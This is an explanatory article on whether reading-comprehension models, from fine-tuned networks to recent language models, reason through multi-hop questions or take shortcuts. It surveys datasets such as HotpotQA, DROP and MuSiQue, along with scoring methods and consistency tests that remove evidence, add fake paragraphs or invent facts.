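# Do reading-comprehension models reason in steps or take shortcuts? What consistency tests show

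## Multi-step reading questions and how they can be answered without the steps

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is a test in which a program answers a question about a passage, and a script compares its answer with one that a person supplied beforehand. The best-known early collection of such questions is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". A SQuAD answer is always a span of text from the passage, and most of the questions can be answered from a single sentence.

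A multi-hop question is one that its writer intended the reader to answer by combining two or more facts, each found in a separate step. An example is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that links the first fact to the second. A simpler question that covers only one step, such as "Who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?", is called a sub-question.

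Around 2019, the programs given these tests were mostly neural networks that researchers had fine-tuned (trained for the purpose) on thousands of questions from the same dataset. By 2026, they were general language models that take the passage and the question as a prompt. It is unclear whether either kind reasons in steps, because a program can often answer a multi-hop question correctly without doing so.

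Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give an example of a multi-step question that can be answered without the steps. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. Two of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question are relevant. One describes the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which dates from 1991 and protects the habitat of bonobo apes. The other is about the bonobo, "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". A reader who follows the steps learns from the first paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, then finds its former name in the second. That reader needs both paragraphs, because the first doesn't give the former name and the second doesn't mention a reserve.

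The other eight paragraphs are about places: a reserve for rare plants in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, and a few Caribbean islets. Goats live on one islet and another is named after the tortoise, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. A reader who knows only that the answer is an animal's name can therefore find that paragraph and copy "pygmy chimpanzee" without knowing what the Lomako reserve is for. The words "formerly called" also appear only in that paragraph, which makes it easier to find.

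That is a shortcut, a way of reaching the correct answer that skips the steps the question's writer intended. Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question needs several hops depends on both the question and its evidence. For example, if the ten paragraphs were joined by a ninth distracting one, about another animal that used to have a different name, the same question could no longer be answered by the shortcut alone.

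### HotpotQA and DROP

The bonobo question comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the dataset behind much of the early work on this problem. The researchers followed hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles to find pairs of linked articles. They showed a worker the two opening paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. The worker also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that together justify the answer. This produced 112,779 questions. For the standard version of the test, the researchers added to each question eight distractors, which are paragraphs that the answer does not need and that may mislead the model. A search program chose distractors that shared distinctive words with the question. In the harder "full wiki" version, the model has to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

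Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions like the one about the bonobo. The rest are comparison questions about two things of the same kind, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Yang and colleagues anticipated that some comparison questions could be answered from a single article. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" requires only the article on Iron Maiden. They therefore had workers also write yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. They also limited their test sets to questions that a strong model of the time had not answered correctly with high confidence. This made the test questions hard but did not ensure that they required two steps. Yang and colleagues read a sample of 100 questions and judged that about 6% required only one of the two paragraphs.

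Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that the workers wrote their questions without seeing the distractors. A worker could make sure that a question drew on both paragraphs, but not that a reader would still need both once the eight distractors were added.

DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 96,567 questions, tests a different kind of step. Each question is about a single paragraph, often a report of an American football game or a passage of history, and the reader has to count, add, subtract or put events in order. In one paragraph, a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the reader has to find the difference in dollars. The answer, 4,300,000, does not appear in the text. To answer "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?", the reader has to find every field goal in the report, count how many each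 player kicked and compare the totals. Another question gives two stops on a king's journey, and the reader has to work out which came first.

Dua and colleagues ran an existing reading program, BiDAF, while workers typed their questions, and let them submit only the ones it got wrong. For the question about the painting, BiDAF answered "$16.3 million". It had found one of the two figures but had not subtracted.

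### Scoring an answer

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, after the script has dropped punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. The script treats each answer as a bag of words. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model supplied, and

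F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". The reference has four words without "the", and the model returned two of them and no others. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best match. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

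EM can give a score of zero to answers that mean the same as the reference. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, list examples such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". F1 can give partial credit to wrong answers. "12 yards" shares half its words with "13 yards" and would earn 0.5, which is why DROP's version of F1 gives 0 whenever the numbers differ.

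HotpotQA scores both the answer and the supporting facts, then multiplies their precisions to get a joint precision and their recalls to get a joint recall. If a model answers perfectly but marks two wrong sentences as supporting facts along with the two correct ones, its joint precision is 0.5, its joint recall is 1, and its joint F1 is about 0.67.

### Correct answers and correct reasoning

One model might reach the answer "pygmy chimpanzee" by using the information about the Lomako reserve, and another by picking the only animal mentioned. Both score 1 on exact match (EM) and 1 on F1, because these scores depend only on the words of the answer. A finer measure of answer similarity would not distinguish the two models either, since their answers are identical.

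Testing a model on more questions of the same kind does not show whether it reasons in steps either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It could have been using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no number of such pictures could have shown which. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, performance fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position. HotpotQA's test questions were produced by the same process as its training questions, so a cue that works on one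 set will usually work on the other.

Supporting facts were meant to test more than a model's final answer, and they partly succeed. But Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) observe in *R4C* that a supporting sentence often contains more than the reasoning needs. One HotpotQA sentence conveys both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second fact matters to the question, so a model can mark the right sentence while using the wrong fact from it.

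Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise a more serious objection in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. In their example, the question is which country gained independence in the year the cold war began. One sentence dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and another gives India's independence with its date. A model can pick out the only sentence about the cold war and, separately, the only one about a country becoming independent. It then gets full marks for the answer and the supporting facts without comparing the two years. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. For reasoning to count as connected, they require at least that information from one supporting fact affect how the model selects or uses another. They concede that what counts as meaningful synthesis beyond that is somewhat subjective, so the requirement can expose bad reasoning, but meeting it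 doesn't prove that a model reasons well.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the steps were missing, because a reader may find both prices for the painting, see that the question calls for a subtraction, and get the subtraction wrong.

### Kinds of shortcut

The bonobo case is mostly answer-type matching. The question shows what type of thing the answer must be, and the text contains only one thing of that type. If a question begins with "who", a model may simply return whatever person it finds. Multiple-choice tests make this even easier. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) describes a question about a person's employer in which only one of the candidate answers, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, could employ anyone.

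Language models can also answer multi-step questions without the steps. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) gave a model a paragraph about Greenfield, the county seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. The second reply was reasonable because the paragraph did not say where he was born, so the text did not support the first answer.

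Word overlap is another shortcut, in which the question's wording leads to the right sentence. Chen and Durrett's example asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that contains "Delhi" also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model that matches words will find it directly. Jiang and Bansal describe a similar question, which asks what the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a body that compiles football statistics. If only one sentence in the ten paragraphs contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", a model can answer without identifying the father.

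Other questions contain redundant clues. Min and colleagues cite one that asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded the Kaiser Ventures corporation. The company had only one founder, so the reader can ignore the shipbuilding clue. Better distractors would fix the bonobo question but not this one, because one fact is enough to answer it whatever else is on the page. Naming the company's only founder is also sound reasoning, though it takes fewer steps than the question's writer intended, whereas answering the bonobo question by naming the only animal mentioned is a lucky guess.

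DROP has its own cues, which come from the habits of the people who wrote it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that the most common answer to DROP's "how many" questions is 2, and that questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph.

Recall from training has become a larger concern with language models, whose training data includes most of Wikipedia. Yun and colleagues asked a model, without giving it a passage, who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and it correctly answered Mike Medavoy. This shortcut skips the passage but not necessarily the steps. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model recalled the whole answer from its training data or recalled the distributor first and then its founder, combining the two facts internally without writing anything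 down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Test builders have two main ways to keep models from answering from memory. One is to discard questions that models can answer without the source material. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning over long texts, tested three language models this way on 1,604 questions and dropped the 190 that several of them answered correctly. The other is to use counterfactual passages, which are texts rewritten with invented facts. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced names and other key details in Wikipedia passages. A question about a Chinese national basketball coach, for example, now concerns an invented Alice Brown, so a model can't answer it by remembering facts about the real team.

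### The test designs

The answer to an ordinary question cannot show how a model reached it. Researchers therefore either change something, which varies by design, and see how the answer is affected, or they examine more than the answer.

| Test design | What it changes | What a reader that takes the steps should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the evidence | Trivedi and colleagues withhold supporting facts; Chen and Durrett withhold the whole passage | Lose the answer |
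| Change the passage | Jiang and Bansal add paragraphs with a false answer; Wu and colleagues substitute invented facts | Ignore the false answer; follow the invented facts |
| Ask the intermediate questions | Tang and colleagues pose each sub-question separately | Answer the sub-questions too |
| Score related questions together | Gardner and colleagues group a question with small variants, most of which have a different answer | Get the whole group right |
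| Rewrite the reasoning steps | One step in the list behind the question, for instance "most" to "fewest" | Give the answer the new steps lead to |
| Alter familiar questions | Names, numbers or wording in a question that models may know from training | Do as well as on the original |
| Examine the reasoning itself | Often nothing in the question; researchers study the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) or the model's internal computation | Find the intermediate result and use it |

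## Tests that remove part of the evidence

Suppose a question needs two facts and a researcher deletes one of them from the passage. A model that depends on both facts should no longer answer correctly. If it still does, it did not need to find the missing fact in the passage.

Some researchers build a model that cannot connect one fact with another. Its score shows how much of a dataset a model can answer without reasoning in steps. Others hide part of the evidence from an ordinary model to find out how much that model depends on connecting facts.

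### Models that read one piece at a time

Chen and Durrett trained a model to pick the sentence that contains the answer. The model scores each sentence against the question separately, so one sentence can't affect another's score. On HotpotQA it picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset of more than 40,000 questions about linked Wikipedia documents, it reached 66.1%. But finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett note that some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers, which a reader can tell apart only by using other sentences. So 57.2% probably overestimates how many HotpotQA questions a model can answer this way.

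Chen and Durrett then removed the whole passage. A model that saw only the question and the candidate answers chose correctly on 59.7% of WikiHop questions, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine wrong options, drawn at random from names in the paragraphs. The model without the passage scored 68.0%, and a stronger model with the passage scored 70.0%. Random options make the test easy, but adding more of them did not clearly separate the two models' scores.

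Min and colleagues built a similar model that reads whole paragraphs. They started from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and fine-tuned it to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model gives its best answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The program then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. When the model reads the next paragraph after the one about the Lomako reserve, it can't use the word "bonobo" from the earlier one.

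The single-paragraph model scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's standard ten-paragraph version. The best model on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76, though on a separate test set. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the single-paragraph model still scored 52.13. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which is enough to find the answer if only one paragraph gives a former name.

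The model did much worse on some comparison questions. Min and colleagues used rules to sort the comparison questions and classed 45% as requiring both articles. An example is whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The model scored 54.46 F1 on these questions, which is close to chance because they usually have only two possible answers. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that a reader can answer from one article.

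### Why one paragraph was often enough

Min and colleagues also tested graduate students in natural language processing on 200 bridge questions. Each question came with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other needed paragraph. The students scored 82.06 F1. A different group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87.37.

To find out why, the researchers examined 100 bridge questions and their paragraphs. They judged that only 27 required information from two paragraphs. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor, and the distractors describe several other universities. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distractors were weak. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs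 had held such a position. A further 26 contained redundant clues, like the question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures, and 8 were one-step questions. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% of HotpotQA questions needed only one paragraph, close to the 8% that Min and colleagues classed as one-step. Most of the disagreement comes from the other two groups, where the wording calls for two steps but the available text or a redundant clue makes one unnecessary.

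Better distractors could in principle fix the 35 questions with weak ones. Min and colleagues tried to find some automatically. For each question, they retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs with a word-matching search, ran the single-paragraph model on them and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. With these as distractors, the model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1. But when they retrained the model on questions with distractors chosen the same way, its score rose to 60.10. The retrained model still could not connect paragraphs, so it must have used other cues. Restricting the distractors to the same type of entity as the needed paragraphs, such as people, lowered the original model's score further, to 40.73, but retraining raised it to 58.42.

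When the single-paragraph model had to search all of Wikipedia for its own evidence, it scored only about 38 F1, but much of that loss came from the search. Using all of Wikipedia may therefore be a weaker remedy than the low score suggests. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.12, and adding the two needed paragraphs raised its score to 53.12. The search often missed the bonobo paragraph, for instance, because the question never uses the word "bonobo".

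### The DiRe probe

These experiments show that a model *can* answer much of HotpotQA without connecting facts. They do not show that a model which reads all ten paragraphs together *does* so. Trivedi and colleagues designed a probe to estimate this for any trained model. They call it DiRe, short for disconnected reasoning. For a question with two supporting paragraphs, it works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the ten paragraphs, and remove one supporting paragraph from the first copy and the other from the second. Neither copy now contains both.
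2. Run the model on each copy, and record its answer and its confidence.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and score it against the reference.
4. Compare this with the model's score on the full ten paragraphs, and take the lower of the two.

So for each question,

disconnected score = min(score with all the evidence, score of the answer kept from the partial copies).

Because the test takes the minimum, a model gets no disconnected score for a question it answers wrongly with all the evidence. The average over the dataset is the part of the model's score that it could have earned without connecting the two facts. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest to connected reasoning.

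One of their questions asks which country gained independence in the year the cold war began. Suppose a model answers "India" with all the evidence and scores 1. The copy without the sentence that dates the cold war still has the sentence about India, and the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8. On the copy without the sentence about India, it gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.3. The test keeps the more confident answer, "India", which scores 1, so the model's whole point counts as disconnected. If the model had answered wrongly on both copies, the disconnected score would be 0 and the point would count as connected.

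Three supporting facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, and the researchers count the reasoning as disconnected if the model succeeds under any of them. In general, *n* facts give 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 divisions. The researchers use the same method to test whether the model can identify the supporting facts, except that they combine everything it marks in the two copies instead of choosing the more confident answer.

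Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had fine-tuned on HotpotQA. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on the answers. It could get 54.4 of those points from the partial copies, so the other 17.5 required connected facts. A much simpler, older network scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points that required connected facts. Almost all of XLNet's apparent progress over the older network was therefore in answers it could also give from disconnected evidence.

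The models had never seen incomplete evidence during training, so they might have behaved oddly on the probe. To check this, the researchers repeated the probe after fine-tuning the models on 1% and then 5% of the partial copies, and the results hardly changed. They also trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe detects disconnected reasoning.

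Still, the 54.4 points are what XLNet could get without connecting facts, and it may have got some of them by connecting facts when it had the full text. Similarly, the graduate students lost only about five points when they couldn't see one of the needed paragraphs, but this doesn't show that students who had both paragraphs ignored one. Someone who would normally check the year may answer India when the year is missing, because it is the only country available. Trivedi and colleagues accept that a model may behave differently with part of the evidence than with all of it.

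They also accept that the probe can misclassify an answer when the model has already learned the missing fact. For example, a model that has learned the Cold War began in 1947 can compare that year with the date of India's independence. The probe counts this answer as disconnected even though the model connected two facts.

### Testing whether a model notices the gap

A reader who connects the facts should notice when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues based a second test on this. They gave the model three versions of the evidence for each HotpotQA question. Two versions each lacked one supporting paragraph. The third had both supporting paragraphs but lacked a randomly chosen distractor, so that the model couldn't use length to tell the versions apart. The model had to judge whether each version was sufficient, and answer the question when it was. It scored zero on a question if it misjudged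 any of the three versions, so a model that always said "insufficient" would score nothing.

The new test was harder to pass without connecting facts. When the researchers trained XLNet to exploit disconnected evidence, it reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. Scoring three items together explained little of this drop, because XLNet's scores barely fell when all three versions kept both supporting paragraphs and lacked only a distractor. Human judges looked at 115 of the other paragraphs and found only two that could replace a deleted one, so the versions labeled "insufficient" were rarely sufficient.

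But the test doesn't fully rule out disconnected reasoning. The XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 to 44.1 F1, which is still high for a model that cannot connect information across paragraphs. It judged whether the evidence was sufficient by counting the paragraphs that looked like supporting ones. If it separately recognised a paragraph about the cold war and another about a country's independence, it could correctly report that nothing was missing.

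Deleting a paragraph can also leave surface clues that it is missing. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of passages with incomplete ones made from the same questions, using a simple classifier based only on features such as length and word overlap with the question. When the passage for one step was missing, the classifier ranked the complete set higher in about 92% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A set that has lost a relevant passage shares fewer words with the question, so a model can learn to detect that a passage is missing without following the reasoning.

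Han and colleagues defeated this classifier by keeping the passages and replacing the bridge entity's name in the second one. The classifier then scored about 57%, little better than chance. But the edits made the passages slightly unnatural. In a separate experiment on HotpotQA, a program that used only the probability a language model assigned to each passage distinguished the original set from the edited one in more than 99% of pairs. High scores on sufficiency tests are therefore weak evidence of multi-step reasoning unless the researchers also test for signs of editing.

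### Building questions that need every step

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent the problem when writing the questions. They explain their aim with a calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. It then gets all *k* steps of a question right with probability *p*ᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier results with probability *r*. The aim is to write questions for which *r* is smaller than *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.9 and the question has four steps, following them all succeeds about 66% of the time, so the shortcut works better if *r* is 0.7.

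They began with one-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. The two questions combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

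Before accepting a pair, the researchers removed the linking name from the second question and gave trained models the remainder, "Who succeeded ___?", with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the first step was unnecessary, so the researchers dropped the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. The researchers also dropped pairs if the models could answer the first question without any paragraph.

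The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains of up to four steps, and paid workers to write each chain as a single question. This produced about 25,000 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. They drew the distractors from the same pool as the supporting paragraphs so that neither kind would stand out. They also kept every single-step question, answer and supporting paragraph in the training set out of the test set.

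After training on equal numbers of questions, a model that could use only one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. A model trained to exploit disconnected evidence scored 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's filter accounted for much of the one-paragraph model's lower score there, since the model scored 59.2 without it. Keeping the training and test sets more separate than an ordinary random split does had an even larger effect, since the model scored 85.1 with a random split.

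Even so, the best full model that Trivedi and colleagues tested on MuSiQue scored only 49.8, so a model given one paragraph could still achieve most of that score. They therefore released a stricter version, which pairs each question with an unanswerable copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A model earns credit only if it correctly identifies which of the two is answerable. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version.

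Some later datasets use human reviewers for a similar check. Reviewers for *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions for language models, must try to answer each question using only its last part or only general knowledge.

### Language models with missing evidence

The scores above are for models from 2019 to 2021. Later language models have learned far more facts in training, so a fact deleted from the text may still be available to them.

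The simplest check is to remove the whole passage, as *NovelHopQA* (2025) does for questions about long stories. Without the story, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 6% of one-step questions and 1% of four-step questions correctly. Replacing the story with an unrelated paragraph made almost no difference. The models clearly needed the story, but this check can't show whether they needed every relevant part of it.

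In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which a model has some relevant text but not enough. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each context from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third dataset contained enough information to answer its question. When Gemini judged the context insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time. Those figures may be too high, because Gemini judged more than half of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient even though MuSiQue supplies the supporting paragraphs.

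Joren and colleagues found that the models could also give many of the correct answers with no context. Other correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers. In some cases, the model appeared to combine the text with its own knowledge. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context named the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model had to take a name from the text and recall the role.

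*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran the most direct test on recent models, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For questions that a model answered correctly with all the evidence, the researchers removed one needed fact at a time and counted how often the model stopped answering correctly. Averaged over the three models, this happened in only 16.6% of removals on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset built from Wikipedia, and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy.

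MuSiQue's filters were therefore not enough to make each fact necessary for these models. Memory is a likely reason, although the models need not have memorised whole answers. Han and colleagues found that a mid-sized Qwen model could answer only 3.5% of their MuSiQue test questions without any passage. But a model that has lost the paragraph about Namibia's first president may well remember that he was Sam Nujoma, and then read who succeeded him. That model has still taken both steps, so keeping most answers after a paragraph is removed is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

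To keep models from answering from memory, Tao and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue questions around invented people and things. They also split some facts across two sentences and added complete false paths that lead to other answers. In one example, the question depends on a manuscript by a man's son, and a false path describes a manuscript by the man's nephew, held in a different museum. A reader who knows only that the answer is a museum can't tell which one to choose.

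They tested these changes separately on 73 questions. In the original versions, the three models could no longer find the answer after 23.3% of removals. With the invented names and rewritten facts, but no false paths, this rose to 57.9%. Much of the increase probably came from preventing the models from answering from memory, though rewriting the facts may have contributed. After the other 42% of removals, the models still found an invented answer, which suggests they were using cues such as answer type. Adding the false paths raised the failure rate to 91.3%.

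Tao and colleagues point out that even this does not prove the models use every step when they have all the evidence. Removing a true fact can leave a false path intact, and a model that was only guessing would probably follow it to the wrong answer. Accuracy with all the evidence is more informative, because the false paths are present too and a guess would often be wrong. On the fully rebuilt versions of the 73 questions, the three models still averaged 82.8%, down from 94.9% on the originals. Six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from an average of 65.5% to 19.5%.

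## Tests that change the passage

Researchers can also test for shortcuts by adding to the passage or rewriting it, instead of removing evidence. Added text can make a shortcut lead to a wrong answer while leaving the correct answer unchanged, so a model that reasons in steps should still answer correctly. Rewriting the facts in the passage changes the correct answer, so the model has to follow the new text.

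### Fake paragraphs that match the question's words

Jiang and Bansal read 50 of HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that 26 had a word-matching shortcut like the one in the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father. They wrote a program to block it. To answer one of their example questions, a reader has to find the headquarters of the company where the Indian singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One paragraph names his employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and another places its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked.

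The program builds a fake paragraph as follows:

1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Replace the answer with a word that occurs in similar contexts. Here "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
3. Replace the company's name with the title of a randomly chosen Wikipedia article.

The result describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian information technology company headquartered in Delhi. It matches the question's words as well as the true paragraph does, but nothing connects it to Warrier, so a model that answers "Delhi" has not followed the steps. The program also adds a real paragraph that mentions the borrowed title. Without this second paragraph, a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else. Each added paragraph replaces a distractor, so the total stays at ten.

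When Jiang and Bansal added four fake paragraphs for each paragraph containing the answer, the EM score of a fine-tuned network fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the questions that the network had answered correctly before and now got wrong, its new answer included text from a fake paragraph. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop alone, because it links most of the new errors to the text added to exploit that shortcut. The fake paragraphs also seem to have been fair, since Jiang and Bansal checked a sample of 50 altered questions and found none in which a fake paragraph contradicted the correct answer.

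But a model that keeps its answer after fake paragraphs are added has not necessarily taken both steps, because some questions can still be answered from one paragraph. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and the paragraph about *The Babadook* both says that it was her debut and names the producers.

Jiang and Bansal then retrained the network with fake paragraphs mixed into its training data, a method called adversarial training. Its score on the altered questions rose from 26.67 to 37.65, while its score on the originals barely changed. A version that also learned to mark the supporting facts scored 34.00 on the altered questions before adversarial training and 44.65 afterwards, almost level with its 45.12 on the originals. With eight fake paragraphs instead of four, its score fell by only about one more point.

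Adversarial training restored most of the performance lost to this kind of fake, but it may not have taught the networks to reason in steps. They may instead have learned to recognise the odd combinations of names that the program produces. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model could not connect paragraphs, yet it also recovered much of its score when they retrained it on harder distractors.

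### Complete false paths

Language models are much harder to mislead with matching words. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Jiang and Bansal's altered questions to three such models. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 on the originals and 51.7 with the fake paragraphs, Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 and 54.6, and Mixtral scored 58.0 on both. Bhuiya and colleagues note a weakness in the fake paragraphs that may help explain this. A fake paragraph shares no name with the rest of the passage, so a model that follows names from one paragraph to the next will never reach it.

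The researchers therefore created fake paragraphs in linked pairs. They took the two sub-questions behind a HotpotQA question, changed a detail in one, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph answering each. For example, one question asks how many people can fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real paragraphs name the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which holds 4,000. They changed "home" to "playoff", so one fake paragraph says the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other says that arena holds 4,500 people. To answer correctly, a reader has to notice that the question is about home games.

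All the models did worse with these fake paragraphs. The table gives their F1 scores, then compares the points lost when the fakes formed a path with the points lost when they came from unrelated pairs. Longformer is a smaller model that Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

| Model | Original questions | With fake paragraphs | Points lost, fakes form a path | Points lost, fakes unrelated |
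|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

The largest drop was GPT-3.5's, from 78.5 to 43.1 with four fake paragraphs, a relative loss of 45%. GPT-4, tested on a smaller set of 250 questions, fell less, from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

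For three of the four language models, performance dropped more when the fake paragraphs formed a complete path. This suggests that these models were connecting paragraphs, because a linked pair should not mislead a model that only matches words any more than an unlinked pair would. A model that answers "4,500" may well have gone from the team to an arena and from the arena to its capacity but overlooked the word "home", which is a reading error rather than a skipped step. Longformer's performance dropped more when the fakes were unrelated, and further still when all of them imitated the paragraph with the answer, as one would expect from a model that relies on matching words.

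Some of the loss could also come from unclear questions. Bhuiya and colleagues found contradictions in 13 of the 132 examples in which they had changed an ordinary word, and discarded those 13. They found none in a sample of 100 examples in which they had changed a name. They then gave five people the relevant sentences, including the misleading ones, and asked them to answer 49 of the questions. The five averaged 70.6%, and their combined votes scored 84.6%.

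Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the fakes do not trouble people, but the study can't establish this because nobody answered the same 49 questions without them. The question about the Maineiacs is also slightly unclear, since a team plays some of its playoff games at home.

### Invented facts

The fakes described so far leave the true facts in place, and a language model may have already learned those facts in training. *CofCA* removes this help by using counterfactual passages. Wu and colleagues changed the details in 300 Wikipedia passages, translated the text into Chinese and back to alter the wording, and generated new questions about it. GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on the new two-step questions. But the questions changed along with the facts, so the new ones may simply have been harder.

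A closer comparison used another 300 passages, all from HotpotQA, with only two-step questions. GPT-4 scored 71.35 EM with the original passages, 65.62 after names and details were replaced, and 63.49 after the wording was changed. The final drop of about two points is a reason for caution about the whole method. Paraphrasing should not change the facts, yet it lowered the score, either because the new wording was harder to follow or because the translation introduced mistakes.

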